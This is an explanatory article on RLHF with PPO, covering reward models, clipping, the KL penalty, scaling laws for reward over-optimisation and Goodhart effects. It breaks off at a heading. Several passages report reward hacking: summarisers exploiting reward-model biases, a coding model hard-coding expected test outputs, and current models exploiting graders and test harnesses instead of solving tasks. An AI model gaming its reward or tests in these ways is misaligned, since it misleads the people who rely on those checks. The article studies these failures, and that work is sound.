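# Early stopping and off-distribution brittleness in RLHF with PPO

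## How reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people judge to be good. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, train a second network to predict those judgements, and then use a reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network. RLHF first became well known through its use with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts that OpenAI used a variant of PPO for ChatGPT and that many early projects elsewhere built on that choice.

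Two claims about RLHF with PPO are common. The first is that developers need to choose carefully when to stop training, because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and past some point the answers get worse while their scores keep rising (over-optimisation). The second is that the resulting models are brittle, meaning they behave well on input that resembles their training data and badly on other input.

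Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) discuss both early stopping and off-distribution brittleness in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by more than thirty researchers of what can go wrong with RLHF. They argue that over-optimisation is hard to detect during a run without human labels for the kind of answer the model is currently drifting towards. They treat stopping as a question of how long to train before collecting fresh labels. Stopping too soon wastes some of the information in the old labels, while training too long leads the model to answers whose scores mean little. They also hold that a model can do badly in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct, since it may have learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

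Casper and colleagues rate the first problem as tractable and the second as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need something other than RLHF. But they support the second rating with studies of systems that competently pursued a wrong goal and a hypothetical RLHF system that ends up pursuing the mechanism that gives out reward. This shows that brittleness can happen, but how often it happens in language models has to be measured.

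An earlier forum post, *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (January 2023), raises related worries. It says that choosing how tightly to hold the model near its starting point "feels arbitrary", and it lists "unknown properties under generalization" as an open problem, while conceding that this problem applies to every technique then in use. "Brittle" can also describe the training process rather than the trained model, as when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) calls RLHF "a complex and brittle process". A training run that is fragile to set up can still produce a model that handles new input well.

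### From demonstrations to a reward model

RLHF starts from a model trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer y. Reinforcement learning researchers call this probability distribution the policy and write it π(y | x).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers by minimising

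L_SFT = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the t-th token of the written answer, y_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over the tokens. The loss is small when the model finds the human answer unsurprising. Developers then set aside a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. This copy is the reference policy, π_ref, and it serves later as the fixed point from which to measure drift.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give several reasons not to stop at training on demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive, and there is rarely a single correct answer for qualities such as tone or harmlessness. People also often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one.

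The next stage collects comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from the public dataset PRISM, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second reply. A dataset of comparisons is a long list of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where x is the prompt, y_w is the winning answer and y_l is the losing one.

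The reward model turns these choices into a number for any answer. It is typically a language model with its final layer removed and a single numerical output put in its place. Write r(x, y) for its score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

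The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and gives one half when the scores are equal. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the dataset:

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the winner scores 2 and the loser 1, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the winner is preferred is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push the winner's score up and the loser's down.

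Adding 100 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Comparisons therefore determine only differences in reward, and the absolute level is arbitrary. A reward of 7 on a training chart does not, by itself, show whether the answers are good.

The reward model captures human preferences imperfectly, partly because people disagree about which answers are better. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of between 63% and 77% in three well-known RLHF projects, whether between annotators or between annotators and researchers. They also show that even careful comparisons can mislead. For example, annotators might always value one kind of answer at 1, and value another kind at 10 on 40% of examples but at 0 on the other 60%, where they overlook its merit. The second kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses most comparisons, so a reward model that fits the data faithfully will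 score it lower. Researchers call the reward model's score the proxy reward because training optimises it as a stand-in for quality.

### The PPO loop

PPO then trains the policy against the reward model. A run repeats a cycle over many batches of prompts and uses four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model, and a value network that predicts reward.

The cycle begins when the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The software records the probability the policy gave to each token. π_old denotes the policy as it was when it generated these answers.

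Then comes scoring. The reward model gives each complete answer one number, which the software credits to the last token. From every token's reward it also subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

r_t = −β × (log π_old(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)), plus r(x, y) if t is the last token

The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for drift. It is called the KL penalty because the total penalty per answer, averaged over answers, is β times the KL divergence, a measure of drift defined below.

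One score for a whole answer is a poor guide to which tokens helped. The value network deals with this. It is usually another copy of the language model, and training teaches it to predict, at each point in an answer, how much reward is still to come. Write V_t for its forecast just before token t. If the forecast rises after a token, the answer is going better than expected, and the surprise at that step is

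δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

with V set to zero after the final token. (Reinforcement learning in general also discounts later rewards. RLHF on language models almost always leaves the discount out.) The advantage of a token, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average choice at that point, combines the surprise at that token with the later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later surprises count. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. This method is called generalised advantage estimation.

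For example, ignoring the KL penalty, a three-token answer might have a final score of 1 and value network forecasts of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The surprises are then 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. Judged only by its own surprise, the second token looks like a mistake, because the forecast fell after it. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.60, so the second token gets some credit because the answer ended well. Lowering λ makes the advantages depend more on the value network's forecasts, including their errors, while raising it makes them depend more on how this particular answer turned out, which is noisy. If the value network is poor, the wrong tokens get credit and blame, even if the reward model is good.

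The last part of the cycle is the update. For each token PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the policy being updated, π_θ (θ stands for the model's adjustable weights), to its probability when the policy wrote it:

ρ_t = π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

It then adjusts θ to increase the average over tokens of

min( ρ_t A_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_t )

The clip function limits the ratio to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and min takes the smaller of the two products. The same pass also updates the value network to bring its forecasts closer to the rewards that followed. PPO commonly takes between one and four gradient steps on a batch, then discards it and samples new answers from the updated policy.

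To see the effect of the clip on one token, suppose that ε = 0.2 and that the policy gave the token a probability of 0.10 when it wrote the answer. The ratio is 1 before the first gradient step. The table gives the objective for three probabilities the token might have after some steps, both if it did better than expected (A = +1) and if it did worse (A = −1).

| New probability | Ratio | Objective if A = +1 | Objective if A = −1 |
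|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.7, still pushes the probability up | −0.8, flat |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1, still pushes the probability up | −1.1, still pushes the probability down |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 1.2, flat | −1.3, still pushes the probability down |

A token contributes no gradient where the objective is flat. For a good token, this happens once its probability rises above 0.12, and for a bad one, once it falls below 0.08. Because the objective takes a minimum, each kind of token is clipped in only that one direction. If a good token's probability has dropped to 0.07, the gradient still raises it, whereas a plain clip would have removed that gradient. A good token's probability can still rise past 0.12, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens also change it.

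### KL divergence

To say how far a policy has moved overall, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For a prompt x it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

with the sum running over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

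Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not symmetric. RLHF averages over the trained policy's outputs, so the divergence is large when that policy favours answers the reference policy almost never gave. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.5, for example, produces a divergence of about 2.8 nats. Abandoning an answer has a smaller effect, and dropping one of two equally likely answers altogether produces only 0.69 nats.

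Summing over all possible answers to a real prompt is infeasible, so, as Lambert explains, software estimates the KL divergence from the reference model by sampling answers from the policy and averaging log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The value for each answer is the sum of the differences for its tokens. Estimates from small samples are noisy, and a single answer can give a negative value even though the true divergence is never negative.

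### Clipping and the KL penalty restrain different things

Clipping and the KL penalty both restrain the policy by comparing it with an earlier version of itself, which is partly why descriptions of PPO often conflate them. Clipping uses π_old, the snapshot that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty uses π_ref, which stays frozen for the whole run.

In one batch, the clip lets the probability of the token from the table rise from 0.10 to 0.12 before the incentive to raise it further disappears. The next batch comes from the updated policy, so the limit is now measured from 0.12, and the probability can reach 0.144. Ten such batches bring it to 0.62 without exceeding the clip's limit in any of them. The KL penalty is still measured against the original 0.10. The log of the ratio between 0.62 and 0.10 is 1.8, so the penalty now subtracts 1.8β from the reward each time the policy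 writes the token. If the reward for writing it is larger than that, the policy keeps writing it.

The clip also limits changes to whole answers only weakly. If every token of a 100-token answer becomes 1.2 times as probable, which is within the limit, the whole answer becomes about 80 million times as probable.

When a run takes only one gradient step per batch, the clip has no effect, because the ratio is always 1 when the software computes the update. Lambert notes that language models are often trained this way. Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, used four PPO update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards (where a unit test or a known answer provides the score instead of a reward model) have also switched off the KL penalty. The limits on how far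 the model moves can therefore differ considerably between PPO runs.

Neither restraint determines how long training lasts. The developer decides that separately, and one way is early stopping, which means ending training while the proxy reward is still rising, or going back to an earlier checkpoint where it was still rising.

### Best-of-n sampling, and what counts as off-distribution

Best-of-n sampling can exploit a reward model without any reinforcement learning. An unchanged model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the same as sampling from the original model, and a larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly. Best-of-n is a useful control for PPO because it changes no weights, so faults can't come from a value network or a badly chosen update size. A fault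 that appears under both methods probably comes from the reward model, while one that appears only under PPO may come from the optimiser.

Off-distribution means unlike the data used in training. The difference may lie in the prompts, the answers, or the setting in which the model acts, such as a tool-using task after training on chat. It also matters which network receives the unfamiliar material, and the two claims from the start of this section differ on this point.

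Training has to be stopped carefully because the *reward model* ends up off-distribution. It learned from comparisons between answers by earlier models, and PPO then changes the policy until its answers look different. Casper and colleagues write that the reward model tends to be inaccurate off-distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go". Lambert describes a mundane case in which the policy keeps reaching the cap that most training software sets on answer length. The reward model then has to score text that breaks off mid-sentence, with unpredictable results. The usual remedy is to score only answers that end properly and give the rest a fixed penalty.

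The brittleness claim is about how the *policy* behaves on unfamiliar prompts or in unfamiliar settings after training. Neither better scores nor earlier stopping would necessarily help. Evidence for either claim is weak evidence for the other.

### Methods in use in 2026

PPO is still in use, but it no longer has the near-monopoly it had in the first years of RLHF. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues listed it among the most widely adopted RLHF methods, and verl, a popular open-source training library, includes default settings for it. Its main rival is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced and used for its V3 and R1 models. GRPO has no value network. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Newer variants, such as CISPO from the Chinese company MiniMax, change how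 the clip works. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* noted that DPO often achieved the best results on academic benchmarks, and aimed to show that well-tuned PPO could do better.

It is harder to establish which of these methods a particular leading lab runs today. Lambert writes that many frontier labs have reported "quietly" that they use one recent refinement. Much of what researchers have learned about PPO should still carry over. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and, in its standard form, a KL penalty against a frozen reference policy, so findings about those parts apply to it directly, while findings about the value network do not.

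## Over-optimisation and how it is measured

Over-optimisation is the stage of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the quality of the answers falls. Researchers call that quality the gold reward. In experiments, they have to measure it with something better than the proxy, such as ratings from careful human judges.

Over-optimisation sets in when more training makes the answers worse. A gap between the reward model's scores and the verdict of careful judges is not enough. If the scores imply a gain of 3 points and the judges find a gain of 2, the scores overstate the progress, but more training may still help. Usage varies, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the standard experimental study, sometimes measures over-optimisation by the size of the gap and sometimes by the point at which gold reward peaks. The gap and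 the decline are worth distinguishing because different errors in the reward model produce them.

### Overfitting, unstable training and reward hacking

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the policy does get better at earning high scores from the reward model, but those scores no longer track what users want. Scoring answers to held-out prompts with the same reward model can therefore catch overfitting but miss over-optimisation completely.

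Over-optimisation can overlap with overfitting, since one way for the reward model's scores to go wrong is that it has overfitted the human comparisons. Lambert describes how Anthropic researchers measured this in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, ran reinforcement learning against one of the models, and scored the policy with both. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the model used to train the policy stopped carrying over to the other. The method needs no human judges during the run, but it can only reveal errors that the two models do not share. If annotators in both halves favoured long answers, both models would overrate length, and both scores would keep rising.

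Unstable training is easier to spot than over-optimisation. The proxy reward stalls, swings or collapses on the training chart, perhaps because the updates are too large, whereas an over-optimised run looks healthy there.

| Problem | Proxy reward, training prompts | Proxy reward, new prompts | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | rises | rises | rises, then falls |
| Overfitting by the policy | rises | levels off or falls | levels off or falls |
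| Unstable training | stalls, swings or collapses | the same | usually the same |

Over-optimisation describes the course of a training run. Reward hacking is a broader term for any policy behaviour that earns reward without doing the intended task. Gao and colleagues class over-optimisation as a special case of reward hacking, as does the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Reward hacking also includes a coding model passing a unit test by writing the expected output straight into the program. That example involves no learned reward model, and the code need never have improved before it went wrong.

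### What human judges saw

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest demonstration with real people. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. To find out how hard they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless, they used PPO to train policies against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with different KL penalties, then paid people to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. With this reward model, penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the supervised model. The most heavily optimised policy in the comparison was about 250 nats away.

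Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference first lagged behind the reward model's predictions and then dropped. Eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with human preference. Each point on this curve is a separate policy, so the curve shows the effect of loosening the penalty, not the progress of a single training run.

Samples from the policy at 250 nats show what kind of summary the reward model scored so highly. For a post about a landlord who had failed to repair a broken fridge for a month, the policy's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", then complained about the effect on the lease, and ended with "pls halp". The other published samples follow almost the same template, whatever the post was about. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey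 the rough gist of the posts.

The pleas for help may come from a small bias in the reward model. In separate tests of the project's finished reward models, the 1.3-billion-parameter version scored a summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even though the posts came from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. Such a bias does little harm when the reward model ranks ordinary summaries, but PPO can amplify it until it shows up in every answer.

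Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern with ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures word overlap between a summary and a reference. When they used best-of-n sampling to select for high ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they selected with a reward model. So any imperfect score can lead to over-optimisation, not only a learned one.

The project's final policies, trained against a newer reward model, had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats, and both still produced good summaries. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

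### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Human judgements cost too much to collect at every stage of dozens of runs, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, the gold reward model, in place of the human. It had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues treated its score as the ground truth.

They then ran the usual pipeline with the gold model as annotator:

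1. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 such pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. Gao and colleagues kept back 10% of the pairs for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the remaining labels.
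4. They optimised against each proxy, with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The optimiser never had access to the gold score. In the main PPO runs, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero because they found that a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

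### The two laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

The square root of the KL divergence, d, behaves more like a distance than the KL itself. If a policy gives two answers equal probability, shifting the split to 55–45 produces a KL of about 0.005 nats, and shifting it to 60–40 produces about 0.020. Doubling the shift roughly quadruples the KL, so d roughly doubles.

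For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for PPO it followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted to the measurements separately for each method and each proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which uses the same letter. In both laws α sets how fast gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

The best-of-n law is a parabola. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. No sampling is needed to find the KL in this case, because it depends only on n:

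KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, gold reward peaks at 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The whole gain is lost at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Best-of-n requires too much compute long before that point, which limits how much gold reward it can lose.

For PPO, the peak comes where the slope of the curve is zero:

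α − β ln d − β = 0, so ln d = α/β − 1

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, gold reward peaks at ln d = 1.5, where d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, and the KL is about 20 nats. Gold reward at the peak is 4.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 1.5), or about 1.8. It returns to zero when ln d = α/β = 2.5, at a KL of about 148 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
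| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The policy achieves more than half of the possible gain in gold reward within the first nat of KL. Between 10 and 40 nats, gold reward is within 8% of its peak, and beyond that it falls steadily. Under this law, gold reward returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of the peak, whatever the coefficients.

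The evidence for the best-of-n law is a little stronger than for the PPO law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result. For PPO, they fitted the curve to the low-KL part of existing runs and checked it against the rest. The PPO law describes the middle and end of a run well but is probably wrong at the very beginning, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Among other formulas, they tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which avoids the infinite slope but extrapolated much worse. Neither law is derived from a theory, and Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward.

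### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, larger proxies gave higher gold reward. In the PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and only β changed, falling smoothly as the proxy grew. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so gold reward equals α. On this fit, a tiny reward model is as good as a large one for the first nat, and the large one does better only after that.

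It earns a lot there, because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α held at 1:

| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.8 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 106 | 3.1 | 786 |

These values of β are also illustrative, but the sensitivity comes from the law itself. A modest improvement in the reward model can move the right stopping point a long way, so the KL value that suited the last reward model is of little help in choosing one for the next.

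More comparison data also raised gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β did not change with the amount of data in a simple way. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues expected larger reward models to need fewer comparisons to do much better than chance, but the larger models did not. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to the set-up. For best-of-n and a related reweighting method, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since fitted a law in which the peak gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

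Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. This is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's weak spots sooner. Two sizes give only weak evidence of a trend, but the result conflicts with Lambert's inclusion of bigger policies in a list of remedies for over-optimisation.

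### Why KL cannot compare different methods

In Gao and colleagues' plots, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, which accompanies the textbook, puts the ratio at about ten to one. This ratio does not show that PPO optimised ten times as hard.

Best-of-n chooses among answers that the initial policy already writes, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO starts each update from the policy the last one produced, so without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of that movement may be irrelevant to the reward. For example, if a policy drifts into British spelling and the reward model scores both spellings alike, KL rises while proxy and gold reward don't change. But a small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little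 KL.

Proxy reward is a fairer basis for comparing PPO and best-of-n, since both methods maximise it. Their gold curves look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward. PPO has a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but its gold reward reaches a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had found something similar with human judges, who rated PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good at equal average proxy reward, although the PPO policy was further from the supervised model.

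A KL threshold may not transfer even between models trained with the same method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) covers runs on Pythia, a family of open models, with a method that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from a reference policy. KL climbed without immediate collapse at 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar KL came with severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion. Gao and colleagues' two policies, which peaked at similar KL, may have been a favourable case. A stopping point such as 20 nats therefore applies, at best, to one model, one reward model and one method.

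### Why gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Ordinary noise in the reward model doesn't explain a decline in answer quality, although picking the highest-scoring answers does partly select for random errors that raised their scores.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this effect regressional Goodhart. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the simplest model, proxy reward is gold reward plus independent noise. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score p is

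E[gold | proxy = p] = p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2, and an answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold reward of 3. The proxy overstates the expected gold reward by an amount that grows with the score, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold reward. Noise like this produces the gap between the proxy and gold curves, but it would never make gold reward fall.

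Heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, is an exception. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether optimising too far is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the idea to RLHF. Relaxing the KL penalty can raise gold reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any proxy reward while its answers are no better than the original model's, with the highest scores coming almost entirely from enormous errors.

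Heavy tails probably do not explain the declines researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them broadly consistent with light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. Independent noise also cannot explain answers worse than the original model's, such as the systematically bad summaries ending in "pls halp". Even if the noise is heavy-tailed, a better answer is still more likely than a worse one to score above any given cut-off, so selecting for high scores can waste effort but can't favour bad answers.

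Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, in which selecting for extreme scores leads to situations where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents, relates the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and interpolation.

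Suppose, for example, that every answer in the comparison data is under 300 words and that quality rises by 1 point per 100 words in this range, but falls by 1 point per 100 words beyond it because readers lose patience. A reward model could learn the first rule perfectly and still give rising scores to a policy whose answers pass 300 words. At 600 words the proxy reward is 6, but the gold reward is back to its starting value of 0, and it falls further as answers get longer. This happens even though the reward model made no errors on its own data. In other experiments with the same kind of instructions, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

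On this reading, regressional effects lower α, and extremal effects produce the β term. That would explain why β fell as the reward model grew, since a larger network may extrapolate better. But this is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and Gao and colleagues ran no experiment that isolated the two effects. Direct evidence on reward-model accuracy is also ambiguous. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with annotators on 70.8% of comparisons between a supervised model's summaries, but on only 62.3% of comparisons between a PPO policy's. Agreement among the annotators also dropped, from 68.6% to 60.4%, so the PPO summaries may have been closer in quality and harder to rank.

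Manheim and Garrabrant describe two more effects. Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal only share a cause. For instance, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this effect would look much like noise. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent works against the measure. In RLHF, that agent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-era models were too weak for this, and warned that the laws might not hold for stronger ones. Lambert's lecture describes current models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. That need not involve deliberate manipulation, but it is a reason to be wary of applying curves from 2022 to the models of 2026.

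### Limits of the synthetic set-up

The gold model is only a reward model, with faults of its own. Gao and colleagues published sample answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n sampling selected the correct answer, "A sponge". With n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes damaging passing vehicles. Both the proxy and the gold model scored the pothole answer higher, and the gold scores were 0.55 for the potholes and 0.48 for the sponge. A policy that learns to raise its gold score in ways that people would not endorse would therefore still count as improving in this experiment.

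Gold models have not become much better at matching human preferences since. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same set-up with a newer 8-billion-parameter model, and its gold model picked the human-preferred answer in 75.2% of held-out comparisons. That may be close to the best possible score, given how often people disagree with one another, but the gold model still differs from the human choice in about a quarter of comparisons.

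The more serious worry is that the proxies and the gold model share errors. Gao and colleagues built both on the same GPT-3 architecture and trained the proxies on the gold model's labels, so the two are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Exploiting a shared mistake does not lower the gold reward. When people are the real standard, quality could therefore start to decline earlier than the scaling laws suggest. The experiment also does not cover mistakes by human judges.

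The data was also cleaner than real data because the gold model's labels were always consistent, whereas human annotators often disagree. Gao and colleagues tried random labels and got noisier results. They used mostly default PPO settings and a single set of instructions, though they also looked at a web-browsing question-answering task, where the curves appeared similar.

For these reasons the fitted coefficients are of little use outside the experiment. The rise and fall itself is better supported, because Stiennon and colleagues found it with human judges, on a different task, two years before anyone fitted a curve to it.

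## What the KL penalty restrains and where it fails

If answers get worse because the policy drifts to places where the reward model is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to make drifting expensive. The KL penalty does this, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026. For a prompt x, training with the penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers y that the policy writes. The coefficient β acts as a price. At β = 0.1, moving one nat further from the reference policy pays off only if it raises the average proxy reward by more than 0.1.

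### The policy that training aims for

This objective has an exact solution. It is the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion and the network could represent any distribution. Writing the KL divergence as a sum and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets is positive, but it does not sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

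π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this solution as "exponentially tilting" the original policy by the reward. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against any other answer by e^(1/β).

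Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is useless, B is good, and C is also useless but exploits an error in the reward model. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their gold rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

| β | A | B | C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 |
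| 5 | 65% | 33% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 54% | 37% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.48 |

Loosening the penalty reproduces over-optimisation on a small scale. As β decreases, proxy reward rises throughout the table, while gold reward peaks near β = 1.75 and then collapses. A strict penalty of β = 5 holds C to 2.5%, but it also limits B's gain to four percentage points.

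The formula treats B's deserved point and C's five undeserved points alike, so the only protection against C is that the reference policy rarely writes it. If the reference policy wrote C 10% of the time and A 61%, C would rise to 22% with β = 5. The penalty is therefore much better at suppressing strange exploits than faults that are common in the reference policy, such as a mild tendency to ramble.

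### The Bayesian reading

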